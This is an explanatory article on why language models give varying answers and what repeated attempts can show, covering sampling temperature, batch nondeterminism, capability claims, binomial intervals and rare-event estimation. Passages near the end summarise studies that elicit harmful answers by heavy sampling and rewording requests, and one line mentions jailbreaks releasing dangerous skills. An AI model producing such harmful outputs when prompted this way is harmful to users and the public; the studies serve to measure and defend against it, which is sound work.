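# How far a model's reported outputs show what it can do when repeated attempts vary

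## Why the same question gets different answers

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that write text one small piece at a time, usually picking each piece partly by chance. A chatbot asked the same question in two new chats will almost always word its answers differently, and sometimes one answer is right and the other is wrong. Yet arguments about what a model can do often rest on one answer, a handful of tries, or a chat that somebody chose to post. How much such outputs can show depends partly on where the variation comes from.

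### How a model picks its words

The pieces, called tokens, are short words, parts of longer words, and punctuation marks. The model takes in all the text so far, including the user's question, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer ends.

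A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the standard formula, in which a token *i* with score *y<sub>i</sub>* has, at temperature *T*, the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At temperature 1, the first has a 73% chance and the second 27%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the chances to 88% and 12%, and raising it to 2 changes them to 62% and 38%. As the temperature approaches zero, the higher-scoring token's chance approaches 100%. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

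One different token early on can change everything after it, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, imagine a model completing a sentence about a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and one more ingredient, where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. The rest of the recipe then has to fit whichever word the model produces. In a mathematics problem, the model might begin with an equation on one attempt and a list of cases on another, and only one of these approaches might lead to the right answer.

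Forks are common. Even if the most likely token had a 99% chance at every step, a 1,000-token answer would follow the most likely tokens throughout only about once in 23,000 runs. Most departures change only the phrasing, but a long answer contains many of them. The problem is greatest for reasoning models, which write out extended working before they answer. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, points out that an early divergence in this working can compound over the many steps that follow.

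### Attempts and success rates

An *attempt* is one run of a model on one question, from prompt to final answer, with no memory of earlier runs. The *success rate* is the probability that a single attempt at a given question succeeds under stated conditions.

Suppose someone gives a chatbot the same logic puzzle in ten new chats, and it answers correctly in six. The natural estimate of its success rate is 60%, but another ten chats could easily produce five correct answers or eight. The underlying rate is specific to the combination of model, puzzle and conditions. Asking again in the same chat would not count as a second attempt, because the model's input would then include its first answer.

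A person who posted only one of the ten chats could have shown a solved puzzle or a failed attempt. A reader could not tell from either one that the model solves this puzzle somewhat more often than not.

In-between success rates like this one occur in practice. *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents (models that carry out programming tasks step by step), ran GLM-5.1 on the same tasks five times. Of 32 test points, the model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. The researchers deliberately picked a mid-range model that would expose such variation, so half is probably a larger share than one should expect in general. A model far too weak or far too strong for a task will get the same verdict nearly every time, even if the wording changes.

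### Why temperature zero does not guarantee one answer

Greedy decoding does not remove all chance on hosted services, where the model runs on a provider's computers and users reach it over the internet, although it should. *GYROval* (2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation, which states that results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic".

Rounding is part of the reason. A language model performs an enormous number of additions for every token, and the computer rounds after each one because it stores only a limited number of digits, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> returns 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but it returns 0.1 if it does the subtraction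 first.

Thinking Machines Lab showed that the order of the additions changes between runs mainly because the server receives different sets of requests. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on traffic. The software splits up its sums differently for small and large batches, which changes the rounding. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is, although nothing from other people's questions leaks into it. A common earlier explanation was that the parallel parts of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, but the calculations that produce a token repeat exactly when the server receives exactly the same set of requests. The numerical difference is usually far too small to matter, but when two tokens are nearly tied, like "eggs" and "butter", it can reverse their order, and the text after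 that point then differs.

To measure the effect, the company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts matched. Both phrases are true of Feynman, so the experiment shows that the texts diverge but does not measure how often a right answer turns into a wrong one.

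LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. With ordinary settings, one test prompt produced as many as 18 different outputs in 50 trials. With the new mode, each prompt produced only one, but the program ran about 34% slower on average. The guarantee of identical outputs covers only a single setup, and moving a model to other hardware can change its answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a small reasoning model's accuracy under greedy decoding varied by up to 9% with the number and type of chips and the batch size.

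Users of many current models cannot choose the temperature. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever a model is using its reasoning mode, and GPT-6 Astra has no way to turn that mode off. Anthropic's release notes, *Claude Platform* (2026), state that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any temperature other than the default. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it, according to company documentation quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam. So when a report says that a model was run "at temperature 0", the setting may have had no effect.

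Even if repeated runs gave identical outputs, they would be less informative than they sound. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable word, so on a yes-or-no question it is right every time if the correct word has a 60% probability and wrong every time if it has 40%. The repeated answer doesn't show how close the two probabilities were. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the draws, has the same drawback, because ten runs with one seed on a fully deterministic system only repeat a single attempt. Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that determinism is the wrong goal for language models, because testing one fixed output understates both what a model can do and how often it fails. They still grant that exact repetition is valuable for debugging and some audits, which seems right, but the distribution of answers matters more than any single answer for judging ability.

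### How much reruns change a score

In 2024, Atil and colleagues tested how reliable supposedly deterministic settings are. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, eight sets of 100 to 282 multiple-choice questions on subjects from European history to college mathematics. Each model answered every set ten times, with the temperature at 0 and the seed fixed, both with and without worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy on a set differed by up to 15% between a model's best and worst runs.

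On the 100 college mathematics questions, with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's median score was 69%. It answered 44 questions correctly in all ten runs, 12 in none, and the other 44 in only some. It never produced the same text in all ten runs of a question. Across the models, longer outputs were less stable. The researchers could only guess at the cause for hosted models, but a small Llama model run on their own machines, without the usual speed optimisations, gave the same results each time. That fits the explanation, proposed a year later, that batching causes the variation.

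*Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of six open models built for Arabic, found much less variation in a November 2026 measurement. The developers ran each model three times on each benchmark (a standard set of test questions), with the same prompts, settings and graders but a different seed each time. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one percentage point. The least stable benchmark, a set of 100 questions about very long documents, had an average standard deviation, or typical distance from the mean, of 3.1 points, and 4.2 for the most variable model. On ArabicMMLU, which has more than 14,000 questions, the standard deviation was 0.2 points or less.

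These results don't show that models have become predictable since 2024, because the two groups used different methods. The Jais team used ordinary random sampling, whereas Atil and colleagues tried to switch it off. The Jais team also reported a standard deviation over three runs, which is naturally smaller than the gap between the best and worst of ten runs that Atil and colleagues reported. The number of questions also affects how much scores vary. If a model had a 60% success rate on every question, its score on 100 questions would typically move by about 5 points between runs through chance alone. On 10,000 questions it would move by about half a point, because lucky and unlucky attempts cancel out.

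A model's total score can therefore stay steady while its individual answers vary considerably. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle-physics software, includes five complete runs of ten models. Their average scores had a standard deviation of only about one point in a hundred, yet in 49 of 280 pairings of model and task, the model passed in some runs and failed in others. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) found the same pattern in seven current leading models. Rerunning them on 100 programming tasks barely changed their scores, although counting only each model's best run out of five would have raised them considerably. A posted chat is one attempt at one question, so there are no other answers to cancel out its variation, as there are in a benchmark score.

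Models also differ in how much their scores vary between attempts. Over three repeats of the visual counting tests in *DecoyCount* (2026), the standard deviation ranged from 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra in one condition to 2.47 for Kimi K3 in another.

### Chance and changed conditions

The variation described so far is between attempts under the same conditions, or as near to the same as a user can arrange. Changing the conditions, such as the temperature, can alter the success rate itself, and averaging over more attempts will not remove that effect. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, found that an older model, Llama-3-8B, solved 58.5% of a set of programming problems with greedy decoding and an average of 31.8% at temperature 1. The wording of the question can also alter the success rate.

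The model may change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 24 June 2026 the company updated the version behind "chat-latest", the name developers use to reach the fast model in ChatGPT. Companies also retire old versions. Anthropic retired Claude Haiku 3 in April 2026, and requests to it now return an error, so an ordinary user can no longer repeat an earlier result from that model. Reasoning effort, which controls how much working a model does before it answers, also differs between users of the same version. OpenAI offers five levels for GPT-6.1 Sol, with "medium" as the default. Tools such as web search and code execution differ between users too, as does the system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the user's first message. Chat apps may add stored user data, such as saved preferences or notes from past conversations.

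How much of this a user controls depends on whether they use a chat app or a programming interface (API), which lets software send requests directly to the model.

| Condition | In a chat app | Through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Choice from a menu; the provider may update what lies behind a name | Often a choice of dated versions, until the provider retires them |
| Reasoning effort | Sometimes adjustable | Adjustable on many reasoning models |
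| Tools | Some can be switched on or off | The developer decides which to supply |
| System prompt | Users can often add instructions but cannot remove the provider's | The developer writes one |
| Stored user data | Users can often switch it off or delete it | Usually absent unless the developer adds it |
| Temperature | Usually no setting | Depends on the model |
| Batching and hardware | No control | No control on a hosted service |

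Someone who runs an open model on their own machines can fix every row of the table, at some cost in speed.

Chance and changed conditions are easy to confuse when attempts are few. If the chatbot solves the puzzle on Monday and fails on Friday, that is hardly evidence that the provider has made the model worse, because with a constant success rate of 60%, two attempts disagree 48% of the time. Conditions can also change without anyone noticing. If the app saved a note about the puzzle on Monday and added it to Friday's chat, the second run is not a fresh attempt, even though it took place in a new chat, and someone reading the conversation later may see no sign of the note.

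## What a model output can be evidence for

### Four kinds of claim

People cite model outputs to support four kinds of claim. An *existence claim* is that a model can produce a given result at least sometimes. A *reliability claim* is that it succeeds at a task most of the time, or at a stated rate. An *absence claim* is that it cannot do the task, and a *comparison claim* is that one model does the task better than another. "This chatbot can solve logic puzzles" could be an existence claim or a reliability claim, so two people arguing about it may interpret it differently.

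Suppose the chatbot solves the puzzle in one new chat. If the solution is hard to guess, that answer establishes the existence claim and refutes the absence claim. It is much weaker evidence for a reliability claim, because a model that succeeds 95% of the time would give a correct answer only 1.9 times as often as one that succeeds 50% of the time. This number is called a likelihood ratio. It measures how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another, and a ratio near 1 barely favours either.

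If the chatbot fails once, that is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability. A model without the ability would always fail, but a model with a 60% success rate would also fail 40% of the time, so the likelihood ratio in favour of inability is only 2.5. Compared with a model that succeeds 10% of the time, the ratio is 1.1. A failure is stronger evidence against high reliability. A model with a 50% success rate is ten times as likely to fail as one with a 95% rate, while the 95% model is only 1.9 times as likely to succeed, so one failure is much stronger evidence against a 95% rate than one success is for it.

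A claim that compares two models needs outputs from both. If one model has a success rate of 70% and another 40%, and each makes one attempt, they get the same result 46% of the time, and the weaker model succeeds while the stronger one fails 12% of the time.

### When a model counts as having a capability

Most accounts of capability require more than an existence claim, even though such a claim sounds like what people mean when they say that a model "can" do something. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start with the crudest test, which credits a model with an ability if it answers one question correctly. They compare this to handing a man one vase and asking whether it is real Ming or a forgery. He might be right by luck, or wrong because the light was bad.

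An even weaker standard is that a model can do whatever it has any chance of doing. The two philosophers imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random with equal probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular 20-token answer is about 1 in 10<sup>94</sup>. Because this is above zero, UNIFORM can answer any question by that standard. So can a real language model whenever the software samples from the full list of token probabilities. An existence claim is therefore only interesting if the result appears far more often than it would by chance.

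According to Harding and Sharadin, most people in machine learning work with a stricter idea, that a model has a capability if under some conditions, such as a particular prompt, it reliably succeeds across many questions of the relevant kind. A failure under a bad prompt then doesn't count against the ability. But this account also counts coincidental success as ability. Kevin could have memorised all the vases in the test, or he could be sorting them by wear in a collection where the forgeries happen to be more worn.

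Their own account deals with this by counting only cases where the model "tries", meaning that aiming at the task is the best explanation of its output. They hold that a model has a capability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. They give the example of a prompt that tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer 57 is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can add. Changing the prompt can show whether the model is adding. If 23 becomes 24, a model that is adding will switch to 58, while a model that is following the instruction will still output 57. If "+" becomes "plus", a model that is adding should give the same answer as before.

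Cognitive scientists also distinguish competence (an underlying capacity) from performance (what someone does with it on a given occasion), a distinction that goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. *Representation in large language models* (2025) observes that people often infer competence from a good score and a lack of it from a bad one, and that neither inference is valid. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) lists reasons a competent model might fail, including test demands unrelated to the skill and interference between processes inside the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that cannot answer in the format a test requires but may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to the possible completions.

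None of these accounts names a percentage, but they differ a good deal in how often they require success.

| Account | How often the model must succeed |
|---|---|
| Bare possibility | Never in practice; any nonzero chance is enough |
| One-question test | Once, in one attempt |
| The usual account in machine learning | Reliably, under the best conditions anyone finds |
| Harding and Sharadin's account | Reliably under some conditions, leaving out attempts in which it was doing something else |
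| Competence | No particular rate; successes are only evidence of the capacity |

Leaving attempts out of the count can change the conclusion. Suppose a model declines 80 of 100 questions and gets 18 of the other 20 right. Its success rate is 18% if refusals count as failures and 90% if they are excluded. The 18% matters to someone who wants answers from the model, while the 90% matters to someone worried that a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, would release a dangerous skill. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence is weaker when a model "tries" on only a narrow range of questions. They also argue that the required reliability depends on the stakes, since even one instance of something like hate speech may be too many.

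### The argument that failures prove little

In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a model that continued whatever text it was given and had no training as a chatbot. People soon posted both its successes and its blunders. The writer Gwern Branwen, in the essay *GPT 3* (2020), replied to the blunders with an argument headed "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence", where sampling means drawing outputs from the model. It has four premises:

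1. A model's output depends on the prompt and the settings as well as on what it has learned, so a bad prompt can make it fail at something it is able to do.
2. What matters is whether any prompt works, and not whether one given prompt does.
3. Success at a hard task rarely happens by accident, but failure has many causes.
4. Nobody can try every prompt.

If these premises are true, a success shows that the model has the knowledge, but a failure shows only that this prompt, with these settings, did not bring it out. Gwern does not state the fourth premise, but the argument depends on it, because a search through every prompt would show whether the model has the knowledge.

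There was good evidence for the first premise. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did worse than chance in OpenAI's paper, but better prompts later raised its score above 70%. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had used AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a modified GPT-3, to screen for questions it failed. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave those questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them.

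For the third premise, Gwern points out that it is hard to ace an IQ test by accident but easy to fail one on purpose. People give absurd answers too, such as the roughly 4% of respondents in some surveys who agree that lizard-people rule the earth, but nobody concludes from this that humans cannot think.

The heading overstates Gwern's position. He wanted critics to vary their prompts, check their settings and look at where the answers went wrong. Once they had ruled out these other explanations for a failure, he was willing to consider that a model cannot do something. In his own test on a parity task, where the answer is always 0 or 1, GPT-3 gave the two answers almost exactly equal probabilities however many worked examples he added. He took this as a sign that the model was not learning the task from the examples at all.

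The blogger nost went further in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), arguing that prompting greatly underestimates such a model's knowledge, because its training rewarded it for continuing a text as the original writer would have, mistakes included. A wrong answer might mean only that the model had continued the prompt as the wrong kind of text. This is less of a problem with current chatbots, which are trained to treat a question as a request for an answer, although they can still misinterpret an ambiguous question.

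Comparisons between models are also hard to interpret. nost notes that if a larger model does better with the same prompt, it may be better at the task or only better at inferring which task is intended. Harding and Sharadin conclude that a fair comparison should test each model under the conditions that suit it best. That seems right in principle, but it only works if the testers put equal effort into finding those conditions for every model.

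### The dispute over nonsense questions

In July 2020 Kevin Lacker published *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, in which GPT-3 answered ordinary trivia questions well and absurd ones just as confidently. It replied that the sun has one eye and that there are three bonks in a quoit. Lacker had used OpenAI's default question-and-answer prompt, which contained five sensible questions with correct answers and gave no sign that the model could object to a question. He wrote that other prompts might do much better.

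Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, changed the prompt to explain that the AI answers normal questions but responds to nonsense with "yo be real", and he included two examples of nonsense. GPT-3 then rejected nonsense questions, including the one about bonks. Cammarata said that he hadn't tried many prompts and might have been lucky, so Arram Sabeti ran a larger test, described in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020). With a longer list of examples in the prompt and the temperature at zero, GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones.

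Both of those counts are needed, because a program that always printed "yo be real" would have caught all 15 nonsense questions but accepted none of the sensible ones. Five of GPT-3's seven false rejections were of questions with no knowable answer, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Caesar. One of the 29 successes came after Sabeti changed his prompt. GPT-3 had rejected a question about how a hard drive works, and Sabeti noticed that both of the "how" questions in the prompt were nonsense. He added two sensible ones, asked again, and counted the new answer.

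Sabeti then rewrote some of the nonsense examples from his prompt as sensible questions, and GPT-3 rejected six of the eight versions. It rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", apparently because one of the nonsense examples had mentioned rainbows and Hawaii. It rejected "Where do people learn to play piano?" but answered "How do I learn to play piano?" These eight were not part of the 36, and Sabeti kept rewording the ones that failed, so they aren't a fair sample. Still, the results fail Harding and Sharadin's test, because the model's responses changed with features that have nothing to do with whether a question makes sense.

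The dispute resumed in 2022, after the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter criticised GPT-3 for answering absurd questions. A LessWrong user called rictic replied in *contra hofstadter on gpt 3 nonsense* with a prompt much like Cammarata's. Ernest Davis suspected that the model was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, which would look like detecting nonsense as long as all the unusual questions were nonsense. Davis (2022) therefore wrote questions that were odd but meaningful. He also let the model say "I don't know", because "yo be real" is a natural reply to a question nobody could be expected to answer, and he published every question he asked with this prompt.

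GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when Davis asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and again when he asked whether any Dutch landscape paintings are within a mile of a hot dog stand. It said it didn't know whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, or whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. When it did give an answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. Davis concluded that the model did better than chance but was "certainly not reliable", and added that the sample was very small.

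These results are all compatible. Cammarata and Sabeti established an existence claim by showing that GPT-3, with a suitable prompt, could reject nonsense and still answer many sensible questions. Lacker's examples are therefore poor evidence for an absence claim. Davis's examples are evidence against a reliability claim, and finding more good prompts for ordinary questions would not change that. Gwern's argument is a good reply to the claim that GPT-3 couldn't recognise nonsense at all, but it doesn't show that the model does so reliably.

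### How far the asymmetry holds

A correct answer can fail to show knowledge for several reasons, the simplest being that it was a lucky guess. The *guessing baseline* is the chance of answering correctly without the relevant ability. For a guesser with no leaning towards any option, it is 50% on a yes-or-no question and 25% on a question with four options. Flipping a coin would give correct answers to ten different yes-or-no questions only once in 1,024 tries, on average. Asking one question ten times gives weaker evidence, because a model that leans towards "yes" for no good reason will be right every time if the answer is yes. Some open questions have higher baselines than they appear to. For example, if a short puzzle asks how many cookies are on some plates, the answer is probably a small number, which makes it easier to guess.

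A model can also answer correctly by using memory or shortcuts instead of the ability being tested. Harding and Sharadin cite a study which found that GPT-4 had memorised most of a public dataset used to test reasoning about cause and effect. They also describe BERT, an earlier language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, partly by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion whose words all appear in the premise. By that rule, "the judge thanked the actor" implies "the actor thanked the judge". When researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell. A memorised answer still supports the existence claim that the model can output it, which may be all a user needs, but it doesn't show that the model can work the answer out.

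The user can supply part of the answer as well. If someone replies "are you sure?" to every wrong answer and stops at the right one, the final message in the chat will be correct partly because the user knew when to stop. nost similarly points out that tuning a prompt brings the tuner's knowledge into the test, which then tests a human and a machine together. The second premise therefore also needs a limit, because some prompt will always work if prompts may contain the solution.

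These problems show that the third premise depends on the guessing baseline, but they don't refute it for every task. If a skill would give the right answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time, a correct answer favours the skill over guessing by 1.6 to one, and a wrong answer favours guessing by 2.5 to one. Here a failure is better evidence than a success, the reverse of what Gwern's heading would suggest. But if guessing would succeed once in a million attempts and the model would succeed once in ten, a success favours ability over guessing by 100,000 to one, while a failure favours guessing by only 1.1 to one.

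Repeated failures are stronger evidence that a model lacks a skill than a single failure is. If each well-made prompt had a 10% chance of bringing out a hidden skill, the first 20 would all fail 12% of the time, and the first 50 only 0.5% of the time. This assumes that the prompts fail independently, which they often won't. Prompts by one writer may share a flaw. A commenter in the forum thread *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* also pointed out that at temperature zero, a prompt can return the same wrong answer every time even though other settings would nearly always produce the right one.

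In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis published the results of 157 tests that Summers-Stay ran for them in August 2020, all but nine of them at two settings. Failures spread across a set like this are much better evidence than a single screenshot, although a defender of GPT-3 could still ask whether better prompts would have helped. One way to answer that objection is to train the model on the task for a while, as nost recommends, so that it no longer has to guess what the tester wants. A model that still fails after this probably lacks the skill. A narrower claim, such as that a chatbot does not solve a puzzle at its default settings, is easier to support because it does not require ruling out every possible prompt.

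According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a single success or failure does not establish whether a model has a capacity. This rule is sound for most tests, but it is too strict where guessing almost never succeeds.

### An answer that is hard to guess and easy to check

The clearest case of this kind so far comes from mathematics. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant is a quantity calculated from the map's rates of change. If it is not zero at a point, no two different inputs near that point give the same output. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, no two different inputs anywhere give the same output.

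In July 2026 the conjecture turned out to be false in three dimensions. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, had used the company's model Claude Fable 5. The mathematician Terence Tao gives the map in a blog post, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to three numbers:

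$$(1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)$$

$$y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)$$

$$2x - 3x^2y - x^3z$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes a page of routine algebra to confirm. The inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone can check with a pocket calculator. The map is therefore not reversible, and the conjecture fails.

Tao judged it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would find such a map. He explains that about 1,300 coefficients must all be zero for the determinant to be constant, but a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

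If a model had been asked a month earlier whether the conjecture holds in three dimensions, "no" would have been correct, but a coin flip would have given that answer half the time and nobody could have confirmed it. The chance of guessing the formula, by contrast, is practically zero. As far as anyone knows, there was no earlier counterexample for the model to memorise or for a user to hint at. The check also doesn't depend on trusting the model or the company that made it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result independently with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, in an entry dated the day of Alpöge's announcement.

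One such output is enough to settle an existence claim, but the claim must be worded carefully. The algebra proves that the conjecture is false. The evidence that an AI found the map is the announcement, which, according to Ramos and colleagues, credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. The output therefore supports the claim that Fable could reach this result when mathematicians chose the problem and put it to the model, but it cannot show how much their guidance mattered.

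The success rate remains unknown, because the formula would be the same, and just as correct, whether the model found it on its first attempt or after 10,000 failures. Estimating the rate requires the number of failed attempts, which can't be determined from the formula.

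## What a few attempts can show

Even a few attempts narrow the range of plausible success rates if the failures are reported along with the successes. The calculations are simple if every result is reported and the attempts are independent, with the same success rate.

### The range of rates behind a score

Under those conditions the number of successes follows the binomial distribution, which also describes repeated coin flips. If the success rate is *p*, the probability of exactly *s* successes in *n* attempts is

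$$P(s) = \binom{n}{s}\, p^s (1-p)^{n-s}$$

where the first factor is the number of different orders in which the successes could come. A chatbot that solves a logic puzzle 60% of the time will get exactly six right in ten chats only 25% of the time, and it will get five or fewer 37% of the time.

A reader knows the score and wants the rate, which is the opposite problem. In 1934 C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published a way to find the lowest and highest rates that are reasonably compatible with a score. The lower limit is the rate at which a score this high or higher would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which a score this low or lower would occur equally often. The range between them is a 95% *confidence interval*, meaning that the method produces a range containing the true rate at least 95% of the time. For 3 successes in 3 attempts, the lower limit is the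 rate *p* for which *p*<sup>3</sup> = 0.025, which is 29%.

| Result | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 0 of 1 | 0% to 97.5% |
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% |

One correct answer rules out very little. Even three in a row are compatible with a model that fails 70% of the time, and five failures in a row don't rule out a model that succeeds half the time. Precision improves slowly, since halving the width of the interval around an estimated success rate takes about four times as many attempts.

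### When something has never happened

People often want to know how common a failure could be if a test never produced it. If an event has probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of *n* attempts without it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a 95% limit allows:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The rule puts the whole 5% on one side because only the upper limit matters here. The intervals in the table put 2.5% on each side, so their upper limit is about 3.7/*n* when *n* is large.

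Suppose a company tests an assistant 300 times and it never reveals a password. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the leak rate is 1%, which would mean 10,000 leaks in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million attempts with no leaks, or about 4.7 million with one. The rule also applies to successes, so a model that solves a problem 300 times in a row could still have a failure rate of 1%.

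### Estimating outputs too rare to count

Popular chatbots get so much use that even very rare failures matter. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per message would happen about 2,500 times a day. Measuring such rates by counting is slow, because it takes about 100 observed events to reach a typical error of 10%. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out that this would take roughly 100 billion attempts for a one-in-a-billion event.

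*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single attempt can miss. Five small open models were given 313 harmful requests, and another model graded their answers. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. These last two figures may be too high, because a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer on 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one.

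To get by with fewer attempts, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model so that the rare output became common, sampled from the altered version, and then corrected for the alteration by giving each output *y* the weight

$$w(y) = \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

where *p*(*y*) is the probability that the original model writes *y*, and *q*(*y*) the probability that the altered one does. If the original would write a certain harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts and the altered version writes it once in 10, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of an event. The average over all the samples is an estimate of the original model's rate, and it is neither too high nor too low in the long run. A single estimate can still be badly wrong if the original has some way of producing the event that the altered version hardly ever uses. Most sets of samples will then miss it and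 come out too low, and an occasional set will include it and come out far too high.

Angell and colleagues report that this method matched their counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough for rates of around 1 in 10,000. But they checked it against counts from 10,000 attempts per request, which is a weak check for the rarest outputs, because one event in 10,000 attempts is consistent with any rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. They also found that an innocuous rewording could greatly change the estimated rate. For one request to Llama, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised the estimate from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

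Yang and colleagues tested their own version of importance sampling on events with known rates, typically the appearance of a particular word somewhere in a text of 50 tokens. They could get a precise rate by adding up the word's probabilities along ordinary runs, even if the word never appeared. They did not let the method under test use this shortcut.

The method first trains an altered copy of the model. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in GPT-2 Small's outputs, 95% of estimates based on 128 samples from the copy were within a factor of about 15 of the true rate. If the true rate were 1 in 100 million, those estimates would be between about 1 in 1.5 billion and 1 in 7 million. For a group of events in 50-token texts, estimating the rate to within a factor of ten took about 1,100 samples, compared with 92 million for plain counting. Even including the training of the copy, the method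 used about 950 times less compute.

The method saved much less computation on more complicated events. When three particular words had to appear in any order, it took one-eleventh as much computation as counting for the rarest combination, which occurred about once in 270,000 texts. For the four more common combinations, it took more computation than counting. All these tests used GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, or Gemma-2, which is about 20 times larger but still small. Whether a word appears is also much easier to define than whether a coding agent deleted the wrong files.

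Liu and colleagues leave the model unaltered. Their program generates many texts in parallel and pauses them at intervals. It copies the unfinished texts that look likely to end in the rare event, drops some of the others, and compensates by adjusting the weight each remaining text gets in the estimate. They tried this on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The best version was about 2.2 times as efficient as simply generating stories and counting the toxic ones, and some versions were worse than counting. Forty repeats of the best version, with about 14,000 samples each, gave estimates that averaged close to the true rate, but the standard deviation of those estimates was larger than the rate.

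They also ran the method of Angell and colleagues on this task. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000, whereas plain counting with the same number of samples would have given about 2.9. So a method that saves 90% of the samples on one task can be less precise than counting on another.

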